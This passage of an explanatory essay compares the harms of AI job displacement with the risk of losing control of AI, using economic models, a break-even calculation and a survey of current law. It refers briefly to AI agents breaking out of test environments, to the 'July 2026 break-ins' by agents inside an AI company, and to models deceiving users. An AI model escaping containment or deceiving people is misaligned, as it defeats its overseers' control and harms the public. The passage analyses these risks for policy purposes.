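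They argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, changed opinion where warnings about AI had not, because viewers already knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By that reasoning, the July 2026 break-ins should make loss of control easier to imagine, because people can now point to a company that it happened to. Someone would have to repeat the message test to find out.

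If campaigners do take the advice, concern about jobs could distract from the risk of losing control of AI, rather than the reverse. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about jobs will make AI a bigger political issue and create demand for laws that reduce all of its risks. But the resulting laws may deal only with jobs. In the King's College survey, 53 per cent of the British public supported a tax on companies that replace workers with AI, to pay for retraining. That might help a laid-off clerk, but it would not stop an AI agent from breaking out of a test environment. Close regulation of AI companies, which 66 per cent wanted even if it slows innovation, could address both risks.

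### News, money and lawmakers' time

An experiment that gives people headlines to read doesn't test how editors choose which headlines to print. If a newspaper has room for one AI story a day and runs a warning about extinction, its readers miss the story about a faulty benefits system that it would otherwise have run. Those readers might care about the benefits system as much as ever, as Hoes and Gilardi found, and still not know about the fault. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, therefore treats their result as evidence that such warnings don't distract individuals, but leaves open what happens to regulators' attention, funding and expertise. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

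Budgets and parliamentary time are also limited in a way that concern is not. A foundation that spends a million dollars on testing agents can't spend the same million on helping displaced workers, however worried its staff are about both. But the money for testing could come from causes unrelated to AI, or from donors who would not have given anything before the subject became prominent, rather than from work on other AI harms.

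*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses each premise of the distraction argument, including the claim that talk of extinction leads politicians to write laws for future AI and neglect the present. It concludes that the argument is largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms has not fallen and in some cases has grown alongside talk of extinction.

Events in late 2023, soon after the loudest warnings, give some support to both sides. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed that October, covered job displacement, bias, fraud and privacy as well as dangerous capabilities. Days later, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work that mostly concerned present harms. But at the UK government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four discussions about risks dealt with catastrophic ones. The organisers said other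 international bodies were already handling the other risks.

Growth in attention to present harms doesn't show whether fear of extinction displaces it, because that attention might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. One summit doesn't show displacement either, because its organisers might not have held it without the talk of extinction. To find out, researchers would need something closer to a natural experiment, such as legislatures that heard the same news about AI but differed, for unrelated reasons, in how much they heard about extinction. They could then compare how many hearings and bills each legislature devoted to jobs.

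## Attempts to weigh the two risks against each other

Money and lawmakers' time are limited, so a government has to prioritize between the two dangers. It can ask how likely each harm is, how large it would be, whether anyone could undo it and how soon it would come. It also has to ask how much extra effort would help and how much others are already doing, because spending on even an enormous danger is a poor use of money if nobody can reduce it.

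### How each worry scores

| Test | Job displacement | Strict loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Near certain for some workers, but the scale is disputed | Estimates run from well under 1% to about 50% |
| Size | Earnings, health and careers of millions | Possibly everyone's life or freedom |
| Reversibility | Economies usually recover, but many workers never fully do | No clear way back, by definition |
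| Timing | Has probably begun for young workers | Years or decades away, if it ever happens |
| Effect of extra effort | Modest, but measurable | Promising in tests, unknown for stronger systems |
| Existing effort | Long-standing public programmes, few designed for AI | A small share of AI research, and some new law |

Job loss is often not fully reversible. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used US Social Security records to compare men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs with similar men who kept theirs. Those who lost their jobs in a recession earned 39 per cent less in the first year, and still earned 15 to 20 per cent less ten to twenty years later. Those who lost them in better times earned 25 per cent less at first and about 10 per cent less in the long run. Most of these men found work again, but it paid less. A government can compensate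 them, which it could not do for people who had permanently lost control of their future.

Job loss is the more urgent risk if urgency depends on when people suffer, because its harm is expected sooner. But workers can retrain after a layoff, whereas safeguards against an uncontrollable AI have to be ready before the system that needs them. Work on those safeguards may therefore need to start first, even though the danger is further off.

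The benefits of extra effort are easier to measure for job loss than for AI control. Fortune (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs study of 40 years of data. Workers who took vocational or technical courses within three years of losing a job had about two percentage points more wage growth over the next decade and were 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again. Some of the difference may be because more determined people sign up for courses. Better training of AI models has sharply reduced misbehaviour in laboratory tests, but nobody knows how far that lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

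On existing efforts to reduce each risk, *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety. This suggests that safety is neglected but doesn't prove it, because companies also do safety work they don't publish. For job loss, unemployment insurance and public training have existed for decades, but in July 2026 hundreds of economists thought them insufficient for AI and called for immediate action, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

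### How much risk faster growth would justify

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, has built two models of the trade-offs. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published the next year, asks when a society should use an AI that would make everyone richer but might kill everyone. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year. With it, consumption grows by 10 per cent, but there is a one-off probability $\delta$ that everybody dies as soon as people start using it. If $U_0$ is total welfare without the AI and $U_{AI}$ is welfare with it, provided people survive, the gamble is worthwhile only if

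$$(1-\delta)\,U_{AI} > U_0$$

The highest acceptable risk depends mainly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called $\gamma$.

| Value of $\gamma$ | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (value falls slowly) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 (value falls fast) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

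The middle row shows why even unlimited wealth justifies little risk. Jones assumes that a year of an average American's life is worth six times what that person consumes in a year. When $\gamma$ is 2, a year of life is therefore worth 6 units of welfare now and could never be worth more than 7, however rich people became. Ordinary growth would also eventually bring much of that gain. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, so an AI that halved the death rate could justify a far larger risk.

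Jones presents the results as a way to see which assumptions matter. The model leaves out some important considerations, such as the option of waiting until the AI is safer. It also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though many people would disagree.

The model also leaves out job loss. It assumes that everyone shares equally in the growth, but a displaced worker might face the same risk of death for little or no gain. For that worker, the acceptable risk would be lower than the table suggests. The case for accepting danger from AI therefore depends on who gets the money, which is one reason the two worries can't be fully separated.

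Growiec and Prettner use a different model and reach a much stricter limit of 0.28 per cent for a one-off risk of extinction. They assume even faster growth, of 30 per cent a year, and a $\gamma$ of 1.5. Both choices would raise the limit in Jones's model, so the difference must come from other assumptions.

### How much to spend on prevention

The second model takes it for granted that companies will build advanced AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks how much of its income a society should give up to make that safer. The risk includes misuse, such as an engineered virus, as well as an AI that escapes control. The central equation is

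$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\eta\times\delta\times v$$

The left side is the share of GDP that goes to prevention, $s$, divided by the share left for consumption. The right side is the product of the effectiveness of spending (the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent), the risk, and the value of a life in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1 per cent and 180, prevention should take about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

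A fuller version produces a much larger figure. Jones assumes that the risk over ten years is 1 per cent, that half of it would remain however much was spent, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The recommended spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. Counting one more generation, as large as the present population, raises the recommended spending to 29.5 per cent.

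Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in the rest, usually because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports that 1 per cent of US GDP would be more than $310 billion a year and quotes Jones as saying that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

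However, the recommended 15.8 per cent is hard to reconcile with Jones's inputs. At $85,000 of GDP per person, spending that share for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. Cutting the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million, as Jones assumes. The model appears to compare ten years of spending with a life valued in single years, so it counts the cost about once instead of ten times.

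If the cost is counted in full, the first dollar spent on prevention buys about 40 cents' worth of safety under the baseline assumptions. The risk would have to be roughly 2.5 per cent over the decade for any spending to pay for itself. Many specialists think the risk is at least that high, so they still have a case for large spending, but that case doesn't follow from a 1 per cent risk as easily as Jones suggests.

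The estimate of effectiveness has the least evidence behind it, because nobody has ever spent $310 billion on AI safety in a year and seen what it achieves. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) adds that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people.

### An illustration: when the two expected losses are equal

A simpler way to compare the two risks is to calculate how likely an AI catastrophe would have to be for its expected cost to equal that of job displacement. This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It covers only the United States over ten years and defines the catastrophe as the death of everyone there.

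Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs estimated in July 2026 that AI would push about 15 million Americans, or 9 per cent of workers, out of their jobs over ten years. He expects the economy to create enough new jobs for them, but they may still lose money, since many people earn less in their next job. Davis and von Wachter put the average loss over 20 years at $77,557 in 2000 prices (about $145,000 in 2025 prices), or 1.7 years of the worker's previous pay.

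To put a dollar value on deaths, US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives this figure for 2025.

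With a population of 340 million, the probability at which the two losses are equal is

$$p=\frac{15\text{ million}\times 145{,}000}{340\text{ million}\times 14.2\text{ million}}\approx 0.00045$$

or about 1 in 2,200. Put another way, job displacement would cost about $6,400 per American, which is also what people would pay, at the government's rate, to avoid a 1-in-2,200 chance of dying.

The next table changes some of the assumptions. The row on deaths uses a finding, which Davis and von Wachter cite, that mature men who lost stable jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s may have lost up to 1.5 years of life. Dividing $14.2 million by 40 remaining years, as Jones does with a lower figure, values each year at $355,000.

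| Assumption | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.045% |
| 11 million displaced workers instead of 15 million | 0.033% |
| Earnings losses typical of unemployment of at least 8% | 0.07% |
| Each displaced worker also loses 1.5 years of life | 0.21% |
| Money prevents 10% of the harm from job loss, but only 0.1% of the catastrophe risk | 4.5% |
| Both of the last two assumptions | 21% |

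The 11 million figure comes from the consulting firm McKinsey, as reported by Constantz in *AI may force 11 million workers into new jobs by 2035*. McKinsey's range is 6 to 16 million, so uncertainty about the number of workers changes the answer much less than uncertainty about prevention does.

Prevention matters so much because money buys only a reduction in harm. If the same budget could remove a share $a$ of the harm from job loss or a share $b$ of the catastrophe risk, the break-even probability becomes

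$$p\times\frac{a}{b}$$

A retraining programme that recovers a tenth of lost earnings can therefore compete with safety research that has little chance of working, even if the catastrophe would be far worse. The figures of 10 and 0.1 per cent in the table are invented. Someone who thinks safety research is as effective as retraining would use the original 0.045 per cent.

That figure is low compared with most forecasts. Even the superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction by AI by 2100 comes to about 0.05 per cent a decade if the risk is spread evenly, which is almost exactly the break-even point. AI specialists' estimates are several times higher. But the risk may not be spread evenly, and most of it may come after the next ten years.

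The average loss of $145,000 may not apply to workers displaced by AI. It describes men aged 50 or under who had spent at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees. Comparable women lost about half as much, mainly because they earned less to begin with. Davis and von Wachter also point out that many ordinary job losses cause little hardship. But IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026) reports that workers displaced by past automation often lost more than other displaced workers. The calculation also leaves out young people who never get a first job, because they have no previous earnings to lose.

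A dollar total also doesn't show who loses the money. McKinsey expects low-paid workers to be almost eight times as likely as high earners to have to change jobs, and losing $1,000 hurts a cashier more than a lawyer. Finally, loss of control might leave people alive but powerless. If that were half as bad as death, the break-even probability would double, but no government publishes a dollar value for that outcome.

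### Whether anyone should use such probabilities

The most thorough objection to this kind of reasoning is that it needs a probability, and nobody has a trustworthy one. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that forecasters can justify an estimate to a sceptic in only three ways. They can count similar past events, as car insurers do, but AI has never caused an extinction. They can calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers do with asteroids, but no such theory exists for AI. The third way is to ask people to trust their judgement.

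A record of accurate forecasts is normally a reason to trust a forecaster, but it is a poor test of how well someone estimates the risk of rare catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1 per cent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger 10,000-fold. Yet with one common scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better.

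Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons, and that a risk estimate its author can't explain doesn't count as one. They therefore want policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development.

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the risk estimates is convincing, but a government that ignores the estimates still has to decide what to do. If it spends nothing on the danger, it is acting as if the risk were very small or prevention useless. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but that prediction is not based on a record of similar events either. A reader commenting on their essay likewise points out that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument.

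Break-even calculations avoid part of the problem because a government only has to judge whether the risk is above or below a threshold, not estimate its exact probability. That is easier when the threshold is 0.045 per cent than when it is 4.5 per cent, because serious forecasters disagree about whether the risk exceeds 4.5 per cent. The calculation can't settle that disagreement, but it does show that the usefulness of prevention is worth debating as much as the probability of doom.

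### Tiny chances and identifiable victims

Another worry is that a large enough disaster will outweigh everything else, including any number of lost jobs, however unlikely the disaster is. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. Counting a thousand future people for every person now alive, for example, would lower the break-even probability from 1 in 2,200 to about 1 in 2.2 million.

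However, Jones's models and the illustration above don't depend on future generations, and they don't allow tiny chances to outweigh everything else. In Jones's second model, the optimal spending is zero if the risk is a tenth of the baseline. Most of the dispute about AI concerns probabilities between about 0.1 and 10 per cent, and people routinely insure their homes against smaller risks. When the probability is minute, a safety policy might have an equally minute chance of causing the disaster, for instance by giving a less careful developer the lead, so nobody can tell whether the policy helps.

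Others object that adding up expected losses leaves out a moral difference. A clerk who loses a job suffers a definite harm and can demand help, while a 1-in-2,200 risk to everyone may never harm anybody. Many people think society has a stronger duty to help someone in visible trouble than to make everyone slightly safer, which is why rescuers will spend millions to reach one trapped miner.

But nobody can yet name most of the 15 million workers either. Until workers lose their jobs, displacement is also a risk spread over a large population. An AI catastrophe would also kill or disempower particular people, including every one of those workers. The objection is much stronger once a worker has lost a job. It then supports compensation, which those who profit from automation could pay for. It is less useful for deciding how to divide a research budget between two future harms.

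### Which remedies help with both risks

Slowing AI down could reduce both risks. Briggs expects unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point in any year if displacement is spread over ten years, and a slower pace would also give researchers more time to test models. But if only adoption by employers slows, workers get longer to adjust while the danger from agents inside an AI company remains. Slowing the development of stronger models addresses that danger directly, though firms could still replace workers with the models they already have.

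Delaying AI would also do harm if AI would lead to cures for major diseases, because people would die in the meantime whom those cures could have saved. Jones's first model gives such benefits great weight. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* also describes an argument that faster progress can reduce total risk by bringing safety technology sooner, but this holds only if safety improves at least as fast as the danger grows.

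Jones suggests taxing the specialised chips that run AI and using the money for safety research. The tax would also make automation slightly more expensive, which might save some jobs. According to NDTV's *Unemployment May Triple In US*, Acemoglu warns that US unemployment could triple within a decade in the worst case, and he wants a tax code that rewards companies for hiring people. He also wants companies to design AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. If such AI left more decisions to people, it could also reduce the risk of passive loss of control.

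Other remedies address only one of the risks. Retraining and wage support do not restrain a misaligned agent. Testing a model before release may reveal that it deceives its users, but a model that passes every safety test may replace more workers, since employers will trust it with more tasks.

### What the law does now

The European Union has the most developed rules on loss of control. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply. Companies that don't sign the code must still comply with the Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Job displacement is not one of them. Signatories also agree to decide in advance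 what level of risk is unacceptable and to report serious incidents.

The United States has no comparable federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and each would leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders.

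Approval before release would probably not have prevented the July break-ins, because most of the agents were copies of a model that OpenAI had not released. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed the warnings that staff missed in May and June. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, which is a long time at the current rate of progress.

Displaced workers in the United States rely mainly on laws that predate ChatGPT. Large employers generally have to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks to people with enough recent earnings. Neither measure does much for graduates who can't find work, even though weaker hiring of young people is the clearest sign so far that AI may be affecting employment. The earnings losses that Davis and von Wachter measured also last much longer than the benefits.

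A growing number of proposals aim to fill these gaps. McKinsey recommends public money for retraining and more timely data on the labour market. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the speed and scale of displacement does not justify failing to help workers now. Advocates of AI safety laws make the same argument about loss of control. The argument is more persuasive for cheap measures that would be useful anyway, such as better labour statistics or prompt reports of incidents, than for expensive ones that would help only if the worst forecasts are right.
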